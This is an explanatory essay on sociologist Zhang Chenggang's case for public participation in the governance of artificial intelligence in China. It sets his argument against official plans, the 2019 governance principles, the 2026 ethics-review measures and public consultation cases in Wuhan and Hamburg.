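# Zhang Chenggang on public participation in the social governance of artificial intelligence

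## Who is Zhang Chenggang, and what place did the public have in China's AI governance in 2019?

Zhang Chenggang (张成岗) is a professor of sociology at Tsinghua University in Beijing who writes on the ethics and governance of new technologies. Zhang argues that ordinary people in China should help to govern artificial intelligence (AI) and need channels for doing so. Public participation here means that people without an official or expert role take part in decisions about a technology. Using the technology or hearing about it from the authorities does not count. Zhang made this argument in a four-page article in 2019 and again in a longer paper with Pan Lu in 2024.

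When the article came out, China had had a national AI plan for two years. In June 2019, an expert committee linked to the science ministry issued eight principles for governing AI. Both documents mention the public, but neither contains a procedure for the public to influence decisions about AI.

### The work that led to the argument

Zhang Chenggang has taught at Tsinghua University since 2002 and directs its Center for Social Innovation and Risk Management, according to the university's English staff profile, *Zhang Chenggang*. The profile lists Zhang's main fields as the sociology of technology, risk and social governance, theories of modernity and globalization, and the ethics of emerging technologies. The department's Chinese staff list, 清华大学's *师资力量*, adds disaster research and science and technology policy.

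Zhang Zhengqing and Zhang Chenggang (2018) took an earlier, philosophical step towards the participation argument in *The Fourth Revolution*. They drew on the information ethics of Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who holds that computing has changed how people understand themselves as deeply as Copernicus, Darwin and Freud did. They thought ethical norms for AI had yet to be built, and offered Floridi's work as material. Their abstract focuses on autonomy. In what Floridi calls third-order systems, technologies act on other technologies through further technologies, with no person in between, and the two authors thought interfaces and protocols became the more pressing problem there. They concluded that, in practice, AI ethics should put responsibility first, though the abstract does not identify who should bear it.

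Zhang Chenggang's 2019 article is 人工智能的社会治理:构建公众从"被负责任"到"负责任"的理论通道, in *Forum on Science and Technology in China* (中国科技论坛), 2019, no. 9, pages 1–4. The title can be translated as "Social governance of artificial intelligence: building a theoretical channel for the public from passive to active responsibility". (The English title in the 2024 paper's reference list is wrong and includes most of another article's title.) The two kinds of responsibility differ in Chinese by a single character: 负责任 is the ordinary phrase for being responsible, and 被 marks the passive. Under passive responsibility, others settle the question of responsibility and the public does not take it up itself, while under active responsibility the public takes on a share. Zhang calls the channel between the two "theoretical", which is more modest than proposing a working institution.

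The 2024 paper is "Participatory ethical regulations: Risk challenges of artificial intelligence era and construction of governance logic", in the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences*, vol. 39, no. 11, pages 1860–1870. It is in Chinese, with an English abstract that calls the central idea "participatory ethical norms" (参与式伦理规约) rather than "regulations". The term means ethical rules on AI that many parties make and revise together. Zhang and Pan cite the 2019 article in the paper, which links this proposal to the earlier one.

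### Governing AI and governing with AI

"Social governance" (社会治理), the phrase that opens the 2019 title, is the Chinese policy term for managing public affairs through the Party, government, organisations and the public together. Sun Baiying (2015), in *治理现代化视阈下基层社会治理的制度建构*, a paper on social governance at the grassroots, argued that closed management by the state from a single centre could no longer cope with a complex and varied society. To strengthen the state's capacity to govern, Sun wanted an open, inclusive system in which government and society govern jointly. Wang Zi (2017), in *我国社会治理创新趋势研究*, a study of trends in the field, gave more weight to keeping society stable. Wang also wanted citizens to take an active part in governing themselves, but with the government both leading and serving their self-government.

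When Zhang wrote, it was already accepted doctrine that the public had a part in social governance and that the government led it. By treating AI as a matter of social governance, Zhang could use familiar official language to ask for public participation. That language does not settle how much the public would actually decide. Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu (2021) similarly proposed the social governance slogan "build, govern and share together" (共建共治共享) as the guiding theory for the ethics of AI in *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策*. Their paper appeared in the same *Bulletin* that published Zhang and Pan three years later.

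The social governance of AI, as in Zhang's title, means steering AI's development and effects through society's institutions and members. Many Chinese authors combine the same words to mean using AI as a tool for governing society. For example, *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a Xihua University journal, treats AI as an instrument that governments embed in social governance. It warns in its abstract that this tool affects those who hold power and the structure around them unevenly, and that the result may be a "technological Leviathan".

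Some writers deliberately combine the two meanings. In *中国式治理现代化视域下的人工智能治理*, Zhang Hui, Zeng Xiong and Liu Peng (2023) describe AI governance as a process in which government, society and the market jointly promote the development and application of AI and also use it to raise human welfare. Zhang Chenggang has also published on both, judging by the titles. A 2020 article in the magazine *Governance* (国家治理) is about modernising social governance through scientific and technological innovation, and a 2021 article with Wang Yuhang is about the "technical logic" of social governance.

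This distinction matters for the public because a government can use AI to forecast people's needs or match their faces on camera without giving them any say in how AI is governed.

### The public in the 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, used both meanings in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council (2017) addressed the plan to provincial governments and central ministries on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The plan is mainly an industrial strategy. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

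The State Council's plan has a section on using AI to make social governance "intelligent", which covers government decision-making, courts, cities, transport and environmental monitoring. A further section deals with public security. The State Council expected AI to help the authorities "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and thought it irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. In the one passage about hearing from people, the government was to forecast public demands accurately and keep channels of communication with the public open. The aim here was to use AI to serve and understand the population, without inviting people to discuss AI itself.

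The material on governing AI is shorter and includes a timetable. The State Council wanted the first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, an initial system of laws, norms and policies by 2025, and a more complete one by 2030. It called for research on civil and criminal responsibility, for a system of traceability and accountability, and for a code of conduct for the people who design AI products. It also asked for "open and transparent" supervision, but did not describe what outsiders could see or challenge.

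The plan is more definite about who would advise. The State Council placed an implementation office in the Ministry of Science and Technology and provided for a strategy advisory committee to assess major policy decisions, with think tanks in support. Ordinary people are instead to receive better services, learn about AI through popular science and school courses, retrain if their jobs change, and make commercial use of open public data. Under the plan's final heading, "public opinion guidance", the State Council told officials to publicise progress in AI through old and new media until its healthy development became a consensus, and to rouse all of society to "participate in and support the development of AI". Participation here means taking part in the technology's development, so it would be of little use to someone who doubted that a particular system should exist.

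Ethics rose on the official agenda over the next two years. According to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, by the German China research institute MERICS, President Xi Jinping called in 2018 for laws, ethics, institutions and regulations to secure AI's "healthy development". MERICS says the leadership was worried about privacy and intellectual property in the short run, and about unemployment and changes in social ethics in the long run. Ordinary people had a stake in most of these issues, which is a reason to consult them, but the leadership could also treat it simply as a reason to protect them.

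### The eight principles of June 2019

On 17 June 2019 the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee issued its *Governance Principles*, subtitled "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence". The document gives general guidance under eight headings: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Experts interviewed for Zhang Zhihao's *China Daily* article *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019) expected scientists and lawmakers to use the principles as a framework.

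New America's *Translation* (2019) names seven committee members, of whom five came from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two from companies, the retailer JD.com and the facial recognition firm Megvii. The chairman, Xue Lan, was a dean at Tsinghua. Zhang was not a member, and nobody on the list represented consumers, workers or a civic group. New America, following Xue, dates the committee's creation to March 2019, while Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, dates it to February. The committee's independence is hard to judge, because in Liu's report Xue credits the government with writing the principles.

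People outside the committee did have some input. According to a one-sentence account in the introduction to the Chinese text, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the drafters collected suggestions online, experts discussed the text repeatedly, and the drafters sought opinions from various parties, which led to a document that embodied a "broad consensus". The introduction doesn't give the number of suggestions, identify who sent them, or include an example of a change that followed from one. New America names only one outside contributor, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist who reportedly sent written recommendations to the committee's first meeting. The online call gave citizens a real chance to contribute, and some may have used it. But without a record of replies, it is weak evidence of participation in Zhang's sense, since the experts could have taken up every suggestion or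 none.

The industry was running a more explicit consultation in the same weeks. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include leading technology firms and universities, published a draft pledge on self-discipline on 31 May 2019. According to a second New America translation, *Translation* (2019), both alliance members and the general public could comment on it until 30 June. The alliance had already chosen the subject and written the draft by the time the public could comment.

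Two of the eight principles bear most directly on the public. Under "shared responsibility", the committee asked developers, users and other parties to have a strong sense of social responsibility, and called for an accountability mechanism to clarify what each is responsible for. The Chinese list of responsible groups ends with 受用者, people on the receiving end of AI, whom New America's translators call "beneficiaries". The official English version, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), includes this group only under "relevant parties". The Chinese wording is more interesting for Zhang's question because it gives responsibilities to people who may have had no hand in building or operating a system. In return, the same principle gives them a right to know about possible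 risks and effects, but not a right to object.

Under "open collaboration", the committee encouraged international organisations, government departments, research institutions, educational institutions, enterprises, social organisations and the public to coordinate and interact in both developing and governing AI. This is the document's clearest recognition of the public, and it goes beyond the 2017 plan because it covers governance as well as development. The committee listed the public last and did not describe how the seven groups would interact.

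The official English version also provides for somewhat broader participation than the Chinese. Under "agile governance", the English version states that governance should be "inclusive" and should engage many stakeholders in improving its institutions. The corresponding Chinese sentence covers upgrading technical means, optimising management and perfecting the governance system, but does not mention stakeholders. The translator may simply have embellished the text, but anyone who relied on the English alone would overestimate what the committee had committed to at home.

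Committee members spoke about the public mostly as people to teach. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Zhang Zhihao that educating developers and the general public about AI's impact was the key to putting the principles into practice. Li Renhan, of Shanghai University, wanted AI experts to talk with legislators and entrepreneurs so that rules would be ready in time, but did not mention talking with the public.

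Zhang's article followed in the ninth issue of that year's *Forum*. Its title shares the phrase 负责任 ("responsible") with the committee's subtitle, perhaps by accident, since the phrase was common in discussions of AI by then. Zhang's title applies it to the public, whereas the committee had written of "responsible artificial intelligence".

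## Why does Zhang think AI should not be left to experts?

Zhang's reason appears to be that AI affects people who have no part in deciding about it, and that these people should take on some of the responsibility. The title of the 2019 article and the abstract of the 2024 paper with Pan Lu both suggest this, but neither contains the word "expert" (专家), so the argument against leaving AI to experts is inferred from them.

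### Two readings of "passive responsibility"

The phrase 被负责任 is odd Chinese because the verb does not normally take the passive marker 被. It could mean that officials, companies and experts take responsibility for the public's interests, leaving people with no responsibility of their own. It could also mean that somebody declares the public responsible without asking them. Chinese internet users popularized this second use of 被 around 2009 with phrases such as 被就业 ("being employed"), which described graduates whose universities recorded them as having jobs when they had none.

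The difference affects what Zhang is asking for. If others have been taking responsibility on the public's behalf, active responsibility means extra work for ordinary people, who would take over some of it. If ordinary people already bear the responsibility, what they lack is a say. The 2017 plan, in which the government was to forecast people's demands, fits the first reading. The national expert committee's 2019 principles fit the second, because they list people on the receiving end of AI among those whose responsibilities need defining.

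The title is ambiguous on its own. The idiom makes the second reading more likely, but a writer who wants the public to become responsible would more naturally start from a public that is not yet responsible.

### What keeps the public out

Other Chinese research describes expert dominance in more detail. In *科学主导型公共政策的公众参与*, which takes China's nuclear safety law as its main case, He Zhiwu and Lyu Yongfeng (2020) say that officials and experts from official think tanks make most of the decisions in policy on scientific matters. Some members of the public are heard because they have relevant expertise, which would include a retired reactor engineer but not someone who merely lives near a reactor. He and Lyu describe the public's role as "assistant participation", expressed through online opinion.

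In *科技政策制定中的公众和谐参与模式研究* (2009), Liu Li and Lu Xiaocheng, both at Tsinghua, described how the science ministry prepared its long-term plan for science and technology. The ministry built a pool of strategic experts and set up research groups made up mainly of them, while the public could send in suggestions through a website. Liu and Lu offered this as good practice, and the drafters of the 2019 AI principles worked in much the same way.

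Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2025), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, analysed official AI policy texts from 2017 to 2024 and found that "top-level design" came first. They recommended bringing users into the core circle of governance, which implies that users are now outside it.

Chinese authors most readily name lack of knowledge as the obstacle to public participation. Liu and Lu considered the public's poor scientific literacy a serious bottleneck, and also complained of incomplete laws and institutions. One of their examples suggests that neither explanation is enough. Chinese hospitals had put patients' representatives on their ethics committees, so an institution existed, but many of the representatives hardly spoke and had no effect. Liu and Lu saw this as passive participation, which they attributed to indifference. However, a patient sitting among doctors may have plenty to say but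 doubt that anyone will act on it.

AI's opacity is a further difficulty. Buhmann and Fieseler (2021) point out in *Towards a deliberative framework for responsible innovation in artificial intelligence* that responsible innovation calls for informed public discussion, which this opacity makes hard.

In the title, Zhang calls the remedy a "channel" (通道). This suggests that Zhang sees the problem more as the public having no way to take part in decisions than as a lack of education, though one word in a title is weak evidence.

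### The argument in steps

The argument can be set out as follows. The steps and their wording are a reconstruction, not Zhang's own.

1. AI's effects fall on everyone.
2. Experts cannot settle questions of value on their own.
3. The people whom AI affects should share responsibility for it.
4. Nobody can share responsibility without the ability to act.
5. The public now lacks that ability.
6. Therefore the public needs a channel through which it can act.

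AI plausibly affects everyone, though not equally. About a quarter of respondents to a 2023 survey, reported in *公众人工智能价值敏感性的测度解析* (Zhang Xueyi, Zhou Zhou and Zheng Yuhan, 2025), rarely or never used AI, but a lender's credit-scoring system can still turn them down. Zhang Xueyi and colleagues also repeat an estimate that AI could disrupt the jobs of up to 76.76% of all employed people within 20 years, though such a forecast cannot be that precise. The burden will differ greatly between, say, a rejected borrower and the bank's shareholders. "The public" therefore includes people whose interests conflict, and a channel open to all of them could still serve the best organised.

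The claim about experts and values is also well founded, up to a point. Zhang Haizhu, in *算法治理中的算法公共性及其实现*, argues that an algorithm's technical features can favour particular political values, and therefore wants many parties to join in its design. In face recognition, for example, an engineer can measure how often a system accuses the wrong person and how often it misses the right one, and can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other, but engineering does not determine which error is worse. This shows only that technical experts are not enough. Officials could reply that it is their job to weigh values on the people's behalf, and that they can do it without asking each time. To justify public participation, Zhang Chenggang needs a reason to think that officials will get the public's values wrong, or that people have a right to speak for themselves.

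Zhang's argument is weakest where it moves from being affected by AI to being responsible for it. A pedestrian whom a driverless car might hit has a claim to protection, and perhaps to a say in where such cars may drive, but it is much less obvious that the pedestrian shares responsibility for the car. Some researchers do count citizens among the responsible parties. *Who is responsible?* (2024), a survey of 525 adults in the United States, treated individual citizens, technology companies and governments as three interdependent parties to AI governance. It found that people's beliefs about each party's responsibility varied with their trust and their ethical concerns. This is evidence of what Americans believe about responsibility, but it doesn't establish that citizens are responsible.

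The step is more plausible if responsibility means helping to prevent future harm. People can reasonably take this on because they have a stake in the outcome, much as residents may join a flood watch without having caused the flood. Responsibility for harm that has already happened should fall mainly on those who caused it. Zhang's active responsibility therefore makes the most sense as the forward-looking kind.

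It is hard to dispute that people must be able to act before they can share responsibility. But if they are not able to act, it follows that they are not yet responsible, and experts could accept that and carry on as before. Zhang's conclusion also requires that people can become able to act and that helping them do so is worthwhile.

Zheng Yongnian's *人工智能时代的社会秩序* (2025) describes AI as a technology whose capability and control are highly concentrated while its users are highly scattered. Scattered people can still refuse a product, complain online or protest, and Liu and Lu mention the 2007 dispute over a chemical project in Xiamen as one of the events that drew public attention to science policy. But people mostly lack a regular way to influence a decision before it is made. Zheng, unlike Zhang, thinks government should play the central role in fixing this, so someone can agree that the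 public is weak and still want stronger officials instead of more active citizens.

### Do ordinary people know enough?

The obvious objection is that lay people know too little about AI to help govern it. The survey by Zhang Xueyi and colleagues is the most relevant Chinese evidence on this, although they designed it to measure what people care about rather than what they know.

The researchers collected 1,052 valid responses online. They used several sampling methods, including approaching people who were easy to reach and asking respondents to recruit others, so the sample may differ from the Chinese population in ways that nobody can calculate. Respondents rated nine values on a scale from 0 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The average ratings all fell between 3.48 and 3.79, so ranking the values by these averages would have meant little.

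They built their ranking differently, using a statistical model to calculate how strongly the rating of each of the nine values was associated with "value sensitivity", the ability to perceive what is ethically at stake in a technology. They could not observe this ability directly, so they estimated it from three further judgements: how widely AI's values matter, how important they are, and whether they will last. Transparency had the strongest association, followed by algorithmic fairness, job protection, the attribution of responsibility, human agency, emotional balance and the fit between AI's goals and human values. Information security and environmental protection had no significant association.

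This list shows which concerns separate more sensitive people from less sensitive ones, though Zhang Xueyi and colleagues tend to read it as a list of what the public cares about most. If nearly everyone rated information security highly, the model could find no association for it. The researchers suggest instead that government action on data protection may have eased people's worries. Yet they attribute the higher scores of people aged 56 and over, compared with those between 18 and 55, to older people's strong concern about information security, which is hard to reconcile with their first explanation. The model is also somewhat circular, since it uses ratings of importance to predict a quantity measured partly by asking about importance.

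The comparison between groups is more useful for Zhang's case, because people who worked in AI did not differ significantly in value sensitivity from people who did not. This fits the view that technical training gives no special insight into what is at stake, but it does not prove that the groups are the same, and the paper does not report how many respondents worked in AI. Sensitivity rose with education and was highest among people with postgraduate degrees. A defender of expert rule could cite that result, which also suggests that open consultations may attract mainly the well educated.

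So the survey is only a partial answer to the objection. It supports asking lay people which harms matter to them, but it does not show that they could judge whether a particular safety test is sound. Zhang's argument does not require them to make that judgment.

People may also know things that regulators do not. Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), in *分布式 AI治理*, argues that regulators understand complex, particular settings far less well than the organisations and individuals in them. A delivery rider, for example, knows how an app's time limits affect driving in the rain. Jiang would still keep central control for AI that causes serious safety or ethical problems, where local knowledge is less likely to be enough.

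Secrecy also causes some public ignorance. Zhang Xueyi and colleagues distinguish systems that even their designers cannot fully understand, where experts are partly ignorant too, from systems that institutions keep confidential. Disclosure would help with confidential systems, and it would be unfair to withhold information from people and then exclude them for not having it. Liu and Lu wanted public participation to grow gradually and in good order, but added that nobody should use this as an excuse to refuse participation or the right to know in the near term.

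Zheng warns that people who misuse AI tools damage their own intelligence. If that is right, the public may become even less competent while it waits to be considered competent enough to take part in AI governance.

### Responsibility without power

The other objection is more serious because it would apply even if the public were perfectly informed. A government or company could welcome the idea of an actively responsible public, change nothing about who decides, and then blame citizens when something went wrong.

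Mei Lirun (2023), in *人工智能企业的权力生产及其政治影响*, argues that AI companies gain power from their data and algorithms, and gain more when the state relies on them for technical help. Mei fears that this may break the basic political rule that those who hold power should also bear responsibility. Algorithms make mistakes, outsiders cannot see how, and each party involved can blame another. Involving the public would give the others one more party to blame.

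A recent proposal shows the danger. *基于分布式责任的社交人工智能隐私保护伦理治理* (2026) deals with conversational AI that people use for company, and holds all participants responsible for harm to privacy, whether or not they intended it. The aim is reasonable, since someone should answer for harm even when nobody meant it, and sharing responsibility should push companies and designers to take more care in advance. But the article also lists the risks that these systems lead users to disclose private information and control their decisions. It is hard to see why users should answer for the leak of information that a system led them to disclose.

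Official proposals can be ambiguous in the same way. Liu and Yang's plan to bring users into the core circle of governance could mean giving them a voice or imposing more rules on them. The national expert committee's principles give individuals some control over their data, including a right to choose and a mechanism for withdrawing consent. That would help someone who wants an app to stop using their photographs, but not a neighbourhood that objects to the cameras.

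Some evidence suggests that the public also wants clearer blame. Attribution of responsibility, which Zhang Xueyi and colleagues defined as being able to trace a bad outcome to a specific party, came fourth in their model. Spreading responsibility across society could make that harder. Zhang Chenggang's proposal avoids this problem only if the public is responsible for helping to make decisions, while companies and officials remain answerable for the harm they cause.

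Zhang and Pan partly answer the objection in their 2024 abstract. They say that participatory norms strengthen both a "balance of rights" and shared responsibility among the parties, so they are not asking the public to take on only duties. The abstract does not list the rights. Its word for "rights", 权利, is pronounced the same as 权力, "power", but the meanings differ. People may have a right to hear about a system without having any means of stopping it.

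## How would ordinary citizens take part?

Zhang Chenggang and Pan Lu recommend four measures: legislation, an ethical assessment system that changes over time, education together with international cooperation, and trials in a regulatory sandbox. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, they do not give citizens a task in any of these. People in China can comment on draft rules or contribute to local projects, but officials rarely explain what they did with the input. The rules on AI ethics review do not reserve a vote for an ordinary citizen.

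### Participatory ethical norms

In *Participatory ethical regulations*, Zhang and Pan (2024) aim for a more comprehensive and balanced scheme of ethical governance through participatory ethical norms. In the abstract, they describe the process as interactive and open, with many parties taking part. "Interactive" presumably means that people who send in opinions get a response. "Open" is less clear, since it could mean open to new participants, to public view or to later revision. An organisation could, for example, publish the minutes of every meeting without letting the public attend.

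The 2019 title names the public (公众), but the 2024 abstract refers only to 多元主体, roughly "diverse actors", translated as "diverse stakeholders" in the English version. Given the link to the 2019 article, Zhang and Pan probably count the public among these actors, but their wording would also fit a committee made up only of officials, professors and company lawyers.

The two authors build their framework from principles, boundaries and pathways, and intend it to address technological, cultural, economic and social risks. The abstract gives no examples of any of these. Their reference list suggests which risks they had in mind. It includes Chinese work on the data risks of generative AI, the ownership of personal data and the responsibility of artificial agents, as well as two works of fiction, including Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*.

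They expect participatory norms to make governance fairer and more efficient. The gain in efficiency is not obvious, because consultation takes time, but it could save time overall if it stops an organisation from buying a system it would later have to withdraw.

### Three questions about a hospital

Zhang and Pan also cite Archon Fung, an American political scientist who compared forms of public participation in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006). Fung asked who takes part, how they communicate and make decisions, and how much influence they have over what the authorities do. Participants may be anyone who turns up, people the organisers pick at random, or professional representatives. They may only listen, or they may state a preference or argue a matter through together. They may have no influence beyond learning something themselves, or they may advise the authorities,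 share the decision or make it.

In an invented example, a city hospital plans to install an AI triage system in its emergency department. The system uses each patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure to recommend who should see a doctor first. The hospital can choose between two settings. Among every 1,000 patients, the cautious setting moves 200 to the front of the queue and misses 2 who need urgent care, while the other moves 120 forward and misses 5. The cautious setting therefore spares three people a dangerous wait but puts 80 more patients ahead of everyone else. Patients may well have a preference between the two.

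An open evening meeting about the system would mainly attract people with free time and some confidence. The hospital could instead draw names at random from its recent emergency patients and separately invite people the system may serve badly, such as older patients who describe their symptoms in dialect. A suggestion box would collect opinions from people who had never seen the figures, whereas a day with a triage nurse and an engineer would let participants question the figures and perhaps change their minds. Participants' influence would depend on whether the hospital only thanked them and installed what it had already ordered, promised a written reply, or let them choose the setting.

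### The four recommendations at the hospital

Legislation could do the most for these patients. A citizen could comment on a bill before it passed, and the law could require hospitals to tell patients when software ranks them, to offer a human decision on request and to answer objections in writing. But Zhang and Pan do not say in their abstract which law they want or what duties it should impose. A law that only required hospitals to consult the public would leave patients' influence as uncertain as before.

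The second recommendation would apply once the hospital was using the system. Zhang and Pan want to keep adjusting the ethical assessment system, changing its criteria as well as rechecking individual products. For example, a woman might notice that the software placed her father near the back of the queue because he described a heart attack as indigestion. Her complaint could lead the hospital to correct its own system. If assessors received many such complaints, they could add a test for vague symptoms to the assessment of every triage system.

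In *Research on Adaptive Mechanisms of Ethical Review of Science and Technology*, Ma gives a more detailed account of how such adjustment might work. Ma borrows the philosophical idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their judgements about cases, their principles and their background theories in light of one another. The daughter's judgement about her father's case could enter that process only if a reviewer heard about it. Zhang and Pan do not specify who may start an adjustment. If only hospitals and ministries can, she depends on one of them to pass on her complaint.

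Education and training would help citizens before they took part. Patients who understood the two kinds of triage error could make better use of their day with the engineer. This understanding might also help patients' representatives speak up on hospital ethics committees, where Liu Li and Lu Xiaocheng described their silence in 2009. Engineers and doctors may need training too, in how to explain a system and how to listen to objections. The effect on any one decision would be indirect, and the abstract doesn't identify who should receive the training. The other half of this recommendation is international cooperation, in which patients have a less obvious role, except perhaps through patients' associations that compare experience across countries.

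The sandbox recommendation comes closest to a procedure. A regulatory sandbox is a limited trial under supervision, and Zhang and Pan cite work on its use in finance. Their Chinese abstract gives its purpose as 法规试点, piloting laws and regulations, so the trial would test the rule as well as the technology. The hospital might use the system in one department for three months, with nurses free to overrule it, under a draft rule that patients may ask for a human decision. Before the trial, a panel of patients could help decide which results should stop it. Afterwards, the panel could judge whether people had understood their right to a human decision and whether anyone with a broken arm had managed to use it.

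This would give citizens real influence if the trial could end in refusal. Zhang and Pan do not say in the abstract who would make that decision, or whether patients could decline to take part. *Generation and Governance of Ethical Risks in Autonomous Driving* raises a related problem. It describes society as having been forced to become a laboratory for testing the technology, and finds existing sandboxes inadequate for conditions on real roads. It proposes moving governance into those real settings, counting public acceptance among the results, and involving many parties to protect the people affected. The same danger exists at the hospital, because a patient whom the software ranks during a trial is a test subject, and being ranked does not amount to taking part in governance.

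### Commenting on the rules

Ten government bodies issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI in spring 2026, and the measures took effect on the day of issue. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026) dates them to 20 March. The industry ministry announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

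The public had a chance to comment first. The ministry published a draft on 7 August 2025, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University later translated. Comparing CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) with the unofficial translation of the final text in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) shows that the ministries made several changes of substance:

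- They added privacy protection to the list of matters that reviewers must examine.
- They dropped a phrase that had limited the duty to set up an ethics committee to organisations with "the necessary prerequisites".
- They barred a service centre, an outside body that carries out reviews for others, from both reviewing and re-examining the same project.
- They no longer asked applicants explicitly to assess the misuse and abuse of a system, only its expected application.

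Members of the public may have asked for some of these changes, but so may companies or other ministries, and neither text links a change to a comment. In Fung's terms, the participants selected themselves, communication went one way, and the participants' influence is unknown.

The article that mentions public participation hardly changed between the two versions. In both, it deals with publicity and education, and the final text encourages participation in the same sentence that calls for raising public awareness of ethics. The article sets out no procedure for taking part.

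### A seat on the ethics committee

The 2026 measures leave most decisions to ethics committees inside the organisations that do AI work, including hospitals, and rely on general rules from 2023 for committee membership. Under the text in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a committee has at least seven members, including experts in the relevant science, people with a background in ethics or law, members of different genders and members from other organisations. In ethnic minority areas, some members must know local conditions. This is the closest the rules come to reserving a seat for an ordinary person affected by the work, but these members also need "relevant ethics review abilities".

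A hospital could still appoint a suitably trained patient. At least five members must attend a meeting, and approval takes two thirds of those present. With five present, four votes are enough, so it would take two patients to block the triage system. In a full meeting of seven, it would take three. Patients would have less influence as advisers, because the measures provide only for expert advisers, who cannot vote.

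The committee's work also gives outsiders little to respond to. Geopolitechs' text gives applicants three working days to appeal a decision, but it gives the people a project will affect no right to appeal. It does require authorities and organisations to keep channels open for reporting violations of AI ethics. The daughter in the example could use one if the hospital had ignored a known fault. She would have a weaker case if she only thought the hospital had chosen the wrong setting, which may not be a violation.

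It is also unclear how much review the triage system would get. The measures cover research, development and "other activities" that carry ethical risks, which may or may not include buying a finished product. They require a second review by outside experts for highly autonomous decision-making systems developed for uses that put health at risk. A system that only suggests to a nurse which patients to see first might not fall into that category. After approval, committees normally check a project at least once a year, or every six months if it needed the second review, so China already has part of the continuing assessment that Zhang and Pan want, though patients have no set part in it. The measures also contain no penalties of their own and rely on existing laws for punishment, as SESEC notes in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026).

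### The experimental bases

China's national experimental bases for intelligent social governance involve far more people. Digital Watch's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025) records a session at a United Nations forum where Su Jun, a Tsinghua professor, described the programme, which the government launched in 2021. It has 92 bases, more than 2,000 settings in which people use AI, and about 30,000 participants. That is about 15 participants per setting, though Su did not explain what counts as participating.

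Su said that studying these settings made it possible to assess social acceptance of the technology, and praised the cases in a new book about them as the work of ordinary people at the grassroots. One base is Tsinghua University Primary School, where pupils and teachers use AI in environmental projects and started a community initiative on environmental protection. The pupils clearly take part, but measuring whether people accept a technology is different from asking them whether to adopt it, and none of the speakers described a case in which participants had rejected a system. Another Tsinghua speaker, Guo Xunhua, said that new national guidelines on intelligent society had gone to the relevant departments and would reach the public soon.

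The bases could still be useful to Zhang and Pan, since they already run trials. A base that published its results and let participants vote on whether to continue would be close to a participatory sandbox.

### The East Lake greenway

In the best-documented Chinese case, the planning bureau in Wuhan invited residents in early 2015 to help design a greenway around East Lake (Shang and Wang, 2026, *Knowledge Democracy in Smart Cities*). This was a use of technology to consult people, so it is evidence about participation in general, not about the governance of AI. On the project's website, residents could draw routes on a map, mark entrances and car parks, answer a questionnaire or upload designs. They sent in more than 1,680 sketch plans, over 500 questionnaires and more than 260 written suggestions. Software turned the drawings into a heat map. The route that residents favoured most, around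 Guozheng Lake, became the core of the network, and the city built it first.

So a large public consultation in China had a visible result, or at least one that matched what people had asked for. The planners might have chosen the same route anyway, and outsiders cannot tell because the bureau decided in private which proposals to accept. Apart from the route, it did not publish what it had done with any of the designs for facilities or scenery.

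Shang and Wang criticize how the project handled people's knowledge. The map that the bureau gave residents lacked basic planning information, such as where people lived and the location of transport hubs. Participants could not discuss one another's ideas, and many of their suggestions repeated each other. At the review meeting, one expert criticized the residents, who had worked from the bureau's map, for seeing only how things looked at present, and said that professional planners could see the past and the future of a problem.

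They compare Wuhan with a project in Hamburg, where the city asked residents in 2016 to suggest sites for refugee housing. Nearly 400 people met in workshops around a digital model of the city, with a moderator to keep order and officials there to answer questions. One regular user of a sports ground saw several similar grounds nearby on the model and conceded that the one they used could be a suitable site. Participants proposed 161 sites. Officials judged 44 suitable, eventually used 6 and kept another 10 for future plans. They published reasons for accepting or rejecting each site at the first stage, but a second committee met in private.

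The Hamburg process also had limits. Protesters had asked for a fair distribution of refugee housing across the city, and the government turned this into a search for more sites. Some participants wanted to mix refugees into new housing for residents, but the organisers could not enter this idea because the model accepted only a location and a number of people. A hospital could limit patients in the same way by asking them to choose between two settings when they wanted more nurses.

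### Would it change the decision?

The danger with all these channels is that people speak and nothing changes. Ethics review in China may already have this problem, even without public involvement. Zhao (2025), in *Model Classification and System Connection of Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Ethics*, describes such review as often formalistic and hollow in practice. If so, a patient who won a seat on the committee might only have joined a formality. Empty consultation can also do harm, because an organisation can later cite it as proof that the public agreed.

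Zhang and Pan do not address this objection in their abstract. Two of their recommendations could help to answer it, since a law can require a reply and a trial can end in refusal, but both depend on details that the abstract doesn't give. Letting the public supervise scientific work as well as advise on it, as Wang and Zhai (2025) recommend in *Public participation in the ethical governance of science and technology*, would also partly answer the objection. For example, patients who had no vote on the triage system could still check a year later whether the hospital had kept its promises.

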